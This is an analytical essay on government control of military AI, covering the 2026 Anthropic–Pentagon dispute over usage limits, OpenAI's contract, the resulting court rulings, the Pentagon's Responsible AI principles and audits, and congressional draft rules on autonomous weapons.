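A state that built its own frontier model might want to hide it from rivals or from its own public, but the electricity required would make this difficult. A cluster of 100,000 of the AI chips that companies were installing in 2024 draws about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes, and the largest clusters have since grown much bigger. Using that much power also produces heat that can be detected from the air. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted at least 33 gas turbines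 running, though the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The data centre wasn't hidden, but a foreign intelligence agency could use the same method to look for one that was.

People who work on a secret project can also expose it. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016 how often large secrets leak, using conspiracies that had eventually been exposed. His lowest figure was about four leaks a year per million people who know the secret. At that rate, a project with 10,000 insiders has a 4 percent chance of exposure each year and about an 18 percent chance over five years. The estimate is rough. His data exclude secrets that never came out, which makes leaks look too common, but he also counted only leaks by insiders and not discovery by spies or satellites, which makes exposure look too rare.

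History suggests that a government can hide a large secret project from its own public more easily than from foreign intelligence services. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and stayed hidden from the American public until August 1945, but Soviet intelligence had agents inside it. The Soviet biological weapons programme used medicine factories as cover, and data centres offer similar cover because one that trains a military model looks from the outside like one that serves a shopping website. A government could therefore probably hide the purpose of a large data centre for a few years, but not its existence.

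A state that developed AI in secret would also still depend on civilian companies. It would need advanced chips, which a handful of firms design and manufacture, and it would have to recruit from a small group of researchers whose colleagues would notice when they left.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic began as a willing supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The usage policy for this work already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Its two prohibitions were on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were only written rules, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

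In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons by email. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

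The capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, by American forces on 3 January made matters worse. An Anthropic executive afterwards asked a contractor about the use of Claude, and Michael later wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

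When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private production. The second threat contradicted the first, because it treated the company as essential rather than dangerous.

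Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

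### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the deal as safer than Anthropic's. Both companies objected to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI also objected to automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. But OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused and tried to protect its limits by other means.

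| | Anthropic's earlier terms | OpenAI's terms of February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Anything the usage policy does not forbid | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
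| Means of checking | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety software, and cleared staff assist |

The weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes itself. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The clause's testing requirement does cite the 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. However, the wording OpenAI published on human control mentions only "Department policy", without a date, and the president ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether a revised directive would change what the contract requires on human control.

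OpenAI strengthened the surveillance wording on 2 March, after the deal had drawn criticism, by adding the ban on tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. It also said that the NSA and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. But Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the provision on intelligence agencies was in the contract. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI said the word "intentional" was "the get out of jail free card".

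OpenAI's technical safeguards are more useful than a promise alone, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can check what customers do with it. Anthropic had no way to do this. OpenAI also argues that a model in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on board. That seems right for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming. The argument is less reassuring for targeting software at a headquarters, which can use a model in the cloud and send a list of targets to a weapon elsewhere.

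Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Both were parties to the July 2025 contracts, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was offering xAI's Grok alongside ChatGPT.

### One company, two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the company did not fit the definition in the older law, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function".

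Much of her ruling concerned whether Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, as Michael's memo had warned. The evidence showed that a deployed model is static, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

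The ruling did not restore the Pentagon as Anthropic's customer. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor, and that only the broader punishment was illegal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. It also decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which is a permitted reason, and not for its opinions about regulation.

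The two courts disagreed less on the technical question than their results suggest. Anthropic has no control over a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it shapes the next one. The appeals judges reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it must eventually take a new version that Anthropic has trained. They are right, but the same is true of every developer. Read broadly, the majority's definition could cover any company that trains a model to decline some requests.

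Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She added that Congress had not meant the law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different laws, and the 2018 designation keeps Anthropic out. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in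 three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits

The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. If one company may forbid a lawful use of its AI because it thinks the law is out of date, another may forbid the use of its AI to defend an ally because it thinks the alliance unwise. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues in a statement from the institute that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

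Company limits could also delay urgent military decisions. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If missiles were ten minutes away and the only software that could coordinate the defence needed such an exception, an officer should not have to depend on reaching an executive in San Francisco. Some critics of the Pentagon share this concern about company control. Khlaaf, who fears that military models have too few safeguards, also thinks it wrong for private corporations to make decisions in war that belong to states.

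The first argument for letting developers set limits is that they know their product. Anthropic trained and tested Claude and concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Refusing to sell it for that use doesn't put Anthropic in command of the military, just as a tyre company doesn't take command of an air force by refusing to sell aircraft tyres for speeds at which they burst. The Pentagon could ignore the warning and buy another company's model.

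The argument about surveillance is different because it rests on the fear that the model would work. Much privacy law dates from a time when watching everyone took more people than any agency had. An agency may be able to buy location records lawfully, and a capable model could follow everyone in them, where analysts could once follow only a few. "All lawful uses" would then permit surveillance that no legislature ever considered. The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and secret programmes seldom reach a court. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are allowed, and that Congress should decide.

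The government's argument is most convincing for systems already in the field, because no army should rely on software that a supplier can switch off during a battle. But Anthropic could not do that, and it had stated its limits before the Pentagon signed. The government has a much weaker case against a company that refuses to sell for certain purposes, provided that the state can buy elsewhere, and Thayer concedes that a company has the right to decline. The question would be harder if only one company had a model good enough for the mission. Its refusal would then be close to a veto, and it would matter a great deal whether the company was right.

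### The memorandum's answer

NSPM-11 settled several of these questions in the government's favour while the lawsuits were still going on. The memo bars companies from disabling a system, altering it or preventing its use without approval, and agencies must enforce this rule through contracts or other means. On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic already met the technical part of the rule. OpenAI's arrangement may be harder to reconcile with the rule, because OpenAI runs the safety software itself and can update it. If the Pentagon has to approve every change, the software's independence as a safeguard depends on the Pentagon.

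Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memo's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the clause as targeting companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, but the text does not specify whether a restriction stated openly in a contract counts as preventing use. The threat of termination may therefore discourage companies from proposing limits that an agency would have accepted.

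An agency that cannot do without a company can grant it a waiver for up to a year, for example for an urgent operation, for testing or to share intelligence about threats. The head of the agency must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The provision is an implicit admission that some suppliers may be hard to replace. To reduce this dependence, the memo requires the security agencies to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors.

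Michael gives a reason for having several suppliers that is unrelated to usage limits. He said the Pentagon had relied solely on one model and would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the Council's second assessment, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the leading AI companies. Both points are reasonable. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against a bad model or an uncooperative developer, but excluding a good supplier leaves it with fewer options.

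### Google and Project Maven

Google had tried withdrawing eight years earlier, under easier conditions. Project Maven used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018, a week after announcing it would let the contract lapse, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That autumn it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with its new principles.

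Maven continued without Google and grew into one of the Pentagon's main AI systems. No public evidence shows that Google's withdrawal delayed it much. The contract was small, the project was young and other companies wanted the work. Google's pledge restrained the company for some years, but by 2022 it had a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance, and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a post arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Google received the $200 million Pentagon contract that July.

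Other developers also loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI prohibited military use and weapons development until January 2024, when it rewrote its rules to allow its work with the Pentagon, according to The Washington Times (2024). Meta followed that November. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers well before the dispute. Within about 14 months, three large developers had given up general bans on military work or weapons, though no law required them to. Commercial pressure seems to have been enough, helped by a growing belief in the industry that China's progress made the work necessary.

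The Anthropic case differs from Maven because the government pushed the company out and the product was more deeply embedded. Claude was by then part of Palantir's version of Maven, where it helped to sort and analyse intelligence. Removing it took longer than the 180 days the Pentagon had set itself, which ran out at the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved, including all of Maven. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's.

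### What the limits changed

The delay did not hold the Pentagon back much, because Claude kept working during the transition. Stan reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026) that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the replacement had no operational impact. Michael said that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Neither man is neutral, since Palantir sells the system and Michael pushed for the designation. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's platform, such as the lack of AI agents, more than the models available on it.

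Anthropic bore most of the cost that anyone has estimated. The company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That is well above the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused in April to suspend the designation. Other developers will have noticed the amount. The Pentagon must have paid for retesting and rebuilding software around new models, but it has published no total.

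The limits' effect on use is the hardest to judge. While the two limits were in force, Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, the limits prevented nothing in the short term, though they might have mattered under a later secretary with other plans.

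The dispute may have had more effect than the limits themselves. Without it, OpenAI would have had less reason to publish its contract language or to add a ban on tracking Americans with bought data. Public pressure on a company that had agreed to sell changed the written terms of a military AI system. How far this changes what analysts do is unknown, because the work is classified.

The government did not manage entirely without Anthropic either. In February 2026 Trump had said, "We don't need it, we don't want it". In April, weeks after his order to stop using the company's products, news reports indicated that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. White House officials met Amodei the same month to discuss working together. The government could replace Anthropic within months for writing reports and sorting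 intelligence, but it turned back to the company for a capability that rivals could not yet match.

This supports a narrower version of premise 2. The state needs the AI industry but can usually do without any one developer. A limit that only one developer keeps will mostly affect which developer the state uses, unless that developer is well ahead. The state would find it much harder to avoid a limit that all the leading developers kept, and there was some support for such a limit in 2026. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But OpenAI had signed its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's deadline.

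## How far safety rules reach the Pentagon's projects

The Pentagon's own rules can cover all the AI it builds or buys, whereas a limit in one developer's contract covers only that developer's AI. The main set of Pentagon rules began in meetings open to the public, and it includes the idea that people should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Between 2019 and 2026, this idea went from an advisory board's report to a statement of principle, then a work plan and finally a draft law, so it is a good test of how far a civilian proposal can advance.

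### Five principles from a civilian board

In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives and academics, to propose ethical principles for AI. Google's employees had just protested against Project Maven, and the Pentagon needed engineers to trust it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the board. In 2019 it held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities and took written comments. It approved its proposal that October, and the Secretary of Defense adopted a revised version in February 2020. Under the five principles, the Pentagon's AI should be:

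- *Responsible*: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what the AI does.
- *Equitable*: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: staff understand the technology, and others can audit its data and methods.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
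- *Governable*: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

The Pentagon's revisions were small, but they removed all mention of harm. The board had wanted it to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people, and to build systems that avoid unintended harm. The adopted text refers instead to minimising bias and avoiding unintended consequences. The four definitions in NSPM-11, the national security memo of June 2026, similarly leave out the people a system might hurt.

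The board's effect is hard to judge. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, already required appropriate human judgment, and engineers had been building off switches into machines long before that. The clearest civilian contributions are probably the principles on bias and on auditing a model's data, since university researchers had done much of the early work on both.

### Sixty-four lines of effort

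Principles alone do not specify what a programme manager should do day to day. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense signed a memorandum that set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, users' trust in the systems, the development and purchase of AI, the checking of requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. In 2022 a further document divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office.

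This history comes largely from *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the review, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to carry it out with their own people and money. The office that cares most about the principles therefore doesn't run most of the projects.

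The office has also lost standing. Until August 2025 its head reported to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. The office now comes under the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes getting new technology to the troops quickly.

Even at its most ambitious, Responsible AI was partly meant to get AI into use faster. According to GAO, the 2022 document argued that trustworthy systems would overcome soldiers' hesitancy and so speed up adoption. That argument was probably the best way to win support inside a military, and it fits premise 3, that states take up the safety findings that serve the mission. But the programme loses much of its purpose once a secretary believes that troops will adopt AI quickly anyway.

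### What reached ten projects

GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most of the projects had taken initial steps towards Responsible AI, and six had identified operational risks. But officials from four projects said their requirements did not align with its tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it was fielded. Only three of the ten authorised posts for overseeing the programme were filled.

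The uncertainty about monitoring is the most worrying result. The principle of reliability commits the Pentagon to testing a system throughout its life, and an AI system's performance can get worse even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a model learns to spot vehicles from pictures taken in summer, and the army fields it in September after it passes every test. By January, snow covers the ground and the enemy has new camouflage. If nobody is monitoring the model, the army may not notice a problem until it strikes the wrong lorry.

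The results on requirements need more cautious interpretation. Contractors build what the requirements specify, so a tenet left out of them will probably not affect the design. However, a project that omits the tenets from its requirements can still be safe. The armed services tested weapons for decades before anyone wrote about Responsible AI, and some of their older testing rules may cover the same risks.

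Ten projects is also a small number compared with the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon reported in February 2026. Even if the ten were a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, and they were not random, because GAO chose which parts of the Pentagon to examine. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own work. People usually describe their own projects favourably, so the officials' admissions are more believable than their claims of progress.

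The survey has no comparison group either, so it cannot show what the six projects that identified risks would have done if the Defense Innovation Board had never met. It does show that the principles had reached some projects but not others more than six years after the Pentagon adopted them.

GAO recommended that the central office define roles in its forum for discussing Responsible AI, decide how often the forum meets, and deal with its staffing needs. The programme was in its sixth year and had still not settled how often to meet, which suggests that few senior people were pressing it. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI, a step auditors take when an agency has not done what they asked.

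The results are patchy partly because the tenets are in a memorandum. The Pentagon has not made them an *instruction*, its form of standing regulation, so a manager who neglects them breaks no regulation. That can't be the whole explanation, because another memorandum changed the programme's direction in January 2026.

### The strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth's AI strategy came with deadlines, monthly progress reports and a threat to budgets. It ranks projects by speed and impact, and says future funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. The tenets had no deadlines, progress reports or funding consequences, so a busy manager will naturally work on what the secretary's staff will ask about next month.

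The strategy's most quoted sentence says that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not specify whose aims a system should be aligned with, though a commander would probably assume their own. The view is defensible as a general attitude, because no AI system is perfectly aligned and a military that waited for one would never field any AI.

The sentence is too broad because it covers every system. If a program that summarises supply reports makes a mistake, a clerk loses an afternoon, so a month's delay to make it slightly better may well be a waste. The same strategy also calls for AI agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A month's delay may do similar harm in both cases, but a mistake by one of these agents can kill people within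 minutes.

The strategy's measurements also favour speed. The strategy requires the AI office to measure how fast projects deploy and how often people use them, but not to count failures. A project that skipped a test would look better in the next monthly report, and any resulting failure might never be reported.

The Department of War set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", and it lists testing, evaluation and certification among the obstacles to remove. The waiver authority covers any requirement the Pentagon has imposed on itself, including the principles, the tenets and many of its testing rules. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and now also oversees the office responsible for Responsible AI, so the same official is in charge of both the safeguards and the process for waiving them.

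The strategy keeps the name Responsible AI but changes what it means. It says the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The five principles remain in place, but the strategy does not mention them, and it orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

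This redefinition conflicts with the principle of reliability. In 2020 the Pentagon promised to give each system explicit, well-defined uses and to test it for those uses. A contract for "any lawful use" rules out only what the law forbids, and nobody can test a model for every lawful use. The Pentagon could still honour the principle by buying a model for any lawful purpose and then approving it for one task at a time. That would take time, and under the strategy, the newest models should also be ready for use within 30 days of their public release.

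Supporters of the strategy have a reasonable case. Soldiers with a two-year-old model may do worse than soldiers with a new one, and a more truthful model is safer in an obvious sense. Some of the Pentagon's reviews surely add months without finding anything. But a board that removes bad reviews can also remove good ones, and the strategy includes no criteria for telling them apart.

### Fewer testers

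Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions to find out which systems work before troops depend on them, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

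The Pentagon then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress agreed, the office would have to drop or shrink tests while the number of AI systems was growing.

A safety rule that depends on testing does little if there aren't enough people to do the tests. For example, a civilian researcher could persuade the Pentagon to adopt an excellent test for hidden triggers in a model, but this would have no effect if nobody was available to run it.

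### What the directive on autonomous weapons requires

The Pentagon's rule for weapons is firmer than a memorandum. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment."

The directive requires broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, according to a Congressional Research Service analyst cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). It does not require a person to approve each shot, though many people think it does. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that the only radars in it belong to the enemy, and launch a drone that finds and destroys radars by itself. The commander has exercised judgment, even though nobody approved the strike.

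The directive's main safeguard is a two-stage review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before troops can use it, the vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary must approve it again. The directive also requires realistic testing, and the 2023 version requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles. That requirement made the civilian board's ideas part of a standing rule, at least for weapons.

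The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some waivers are easy to justify, such as when a new kind of enemy drone is killing soldiers every day and a commander cannot wait for two rounds of meetings in Washington. The danger is that the need lasts for years and a weapon that skipped the review becomes standard equipment.

Some important systems may fall outside the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions. The definition matters most for software that recommends targets, which isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense because it doesn't fire anything. But if it produces hundreds of recommendations a day and an officer has a few seconds for each, the software does most of the selecting.

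NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Under the order, the changes should account for AI's growing capabilities and ensure that systems respect the chain of command. An update could do both and still weaken the review the directive requires or drop its reference to the five principles.

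### The Senate's draft rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets defence policy each year. The rules were the committee's first attempt to regulate this field, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Congress has passed the act every year for more than six decades, so legislators try to attach their proposals to it.

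The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and spells out more of what it requires. As the Arms Control Association describes the text, a system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it and intervene or stop it;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of how and why it selected targets.

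The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The test office would have to make sure that systems work against an enemy who adapts to them, which fortiss found missing from civilian methods. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

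The draft law thus includes the off switch from 2019 and describes it in more detail than the board did. The repository might be more useful. The Pentagon's January strategy doesn't require anyone to count failures. Airlines became much safer partly because investigators could study near misses, and a repository would let engineers in one military service learn from near misses in another. Civilian researchers would benefit only if the Pentagon released some of the data.

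None of this would stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its nuclear ban is the only rule that prohibits a kind of system outright, and it would require little change, because the Pentagon had already stated in 2022 that a person would remain involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed also banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out.

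The other rules are also less strict than they appear. The committee borrowed from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, published on the government site govinfo, that requires supervision and a means of stopping the weapon only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that an off switch is not practicable in a drone built to fly where the enemy jams every radio signal. The argument would often be correct, since such a drone could not receive an order to stop, but these are also the drones that people control least.

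A bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) is meant to match the amount of human judgment to the danger. It sorts autonomous weapons into two levels, depending on whether a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or a moderate to high risk. This is closer to the older engineering approach, which begins with the harm a failure could cause. It would also avoid the main fault of the January strategy, which treats risk the same way for every system.

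The House of Representatives' draft would instead have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy and add procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would also extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst at the Hudson Institute called a "big change". The directive would then cover software that recommends targets, which rules about off switches on weapons would not.

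### Where the draft came from

In February, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Less than four months later, a Senate committee voted to put similar limits into law for every supplier. The committee's draft would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, although the Arms Control Association considers these protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

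Several of these provisions would probably have reached Congress eventually, even without the dispute. The phrase about human judgment dates from 2012, and legislators from both parties had proposed the nuclear ban in 2023. But the dispute seems to have brought the provisions forward and gathered them in one bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that closely followed a Democratic bill, which is unusual enough to suggest that the subject had become urgent.

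This counts against premise 2, or at least against the conclusion people draw from it. A company's limit can warn people of a problem even if it fails to restrain the state. The state could do without Anthropic's model, but doing so drew attention to the gap in the law that Anthropic had complained about.

### A command for autonomous weapons

While Congress was debating the rules, the Pentagon began setting up an organisation to fight with these weapons. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech to the armed forces on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It should begin work late in 2027, according to Trevithick (2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each armed service will have its own branch of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’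 of Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December an internal memo had set the first deadlines.

The Senate committee's bill would set up a similar command, responsible for training, doctrine and the use of robotic systems in operations. The bill would thus restrain autonomous weapons but also create a powerful institution with an interest in having more of them.

The command could matter more to safety than any single rule. Neither the directive nor the Senate draft defines what level of human judgment is "appropriate", so the people who write doctrine and train operators will largely decide it. They could teach officers to check a target area carefully before launching a drone swarm, or to trust the software. MacKenzie's history of missile guidance suggests that such habits form early and depend on how an institution understands its purpose. The period before the command opens is probably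 the easiest time for outsiders to influence them. Research showing how often tired operators accept a wrong recommendation would be useful to the people writing the first training manual.

### The negotiated bill of December 2026

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, and the Senate's version stalled. Negotiators then worked out a common text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reports that both chambers published versions that day.

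It remains unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, its incident repository and its nuclear launch ban, or the House's plan to extend the directive to mission planning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains narrower provisions on autonomy, including standards for autonomous defences against small drones and requirements for uncrewed ships. It also has sections on test sites and on an alternative route through testing.

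### What a law adds

Several laws on military AI are already in force, so it is possible to judge what legislation achieves without waiting for the new bill. The rules described so far differ most in who can set them aside:

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles and six tenets | The secretary or deputy secretary, by signing another memorandum | The Barrier Removal Board |
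| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, which must then brief Congress within 30 days | The deputy secretary, and the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days |
| Acts of Congress in force | Congress | Nobody at the Pentagon, unless the act allows it |
| The Senate draft of June 2026, if enacted | Congress | Unclear, because the draft does not address the directive's waiver |

The first Trump administration adopted the principles, the Biden administration built a programme on them, and Hegseth gave the programme a new meaning, each time on one official's signature. Changing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and normally the president's agreement, so a new secretary can't rewrite it alone. A test engineer whose project is late can also tell an impatient superior that the law requires the test, which is a much stronger position than citing a principle.

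Much of the Senate draft repeats what the directive already says, so it might change little in its first year. It would matter later, if a secretary wanted to abolish the review and found that only Congress could. Writing an existing practice into law protects it from future leaders, and this is easier when the Pentagon has already accepted the practice, as it has here.

Laws also require the Pentagon to disclose some of what it is doing. Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has added to these duties year by year. The 2024 act requires a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and fielded. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver in unclassified form, stating the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. A Senate committee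 asked for the GAO review, without which outsiders would not know that seven of the ten oversight posts were empty.

The annual report partly solves a problem from the history of nuclear safety, in which engineers' warnings about an unsafe missile made progress only after a senator happened to hear their briefing. The report puts the subject in front of legislators whether or not any of them happens to be interested. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that nothing requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than first expected, so an urgent exception could quietly become permanent.

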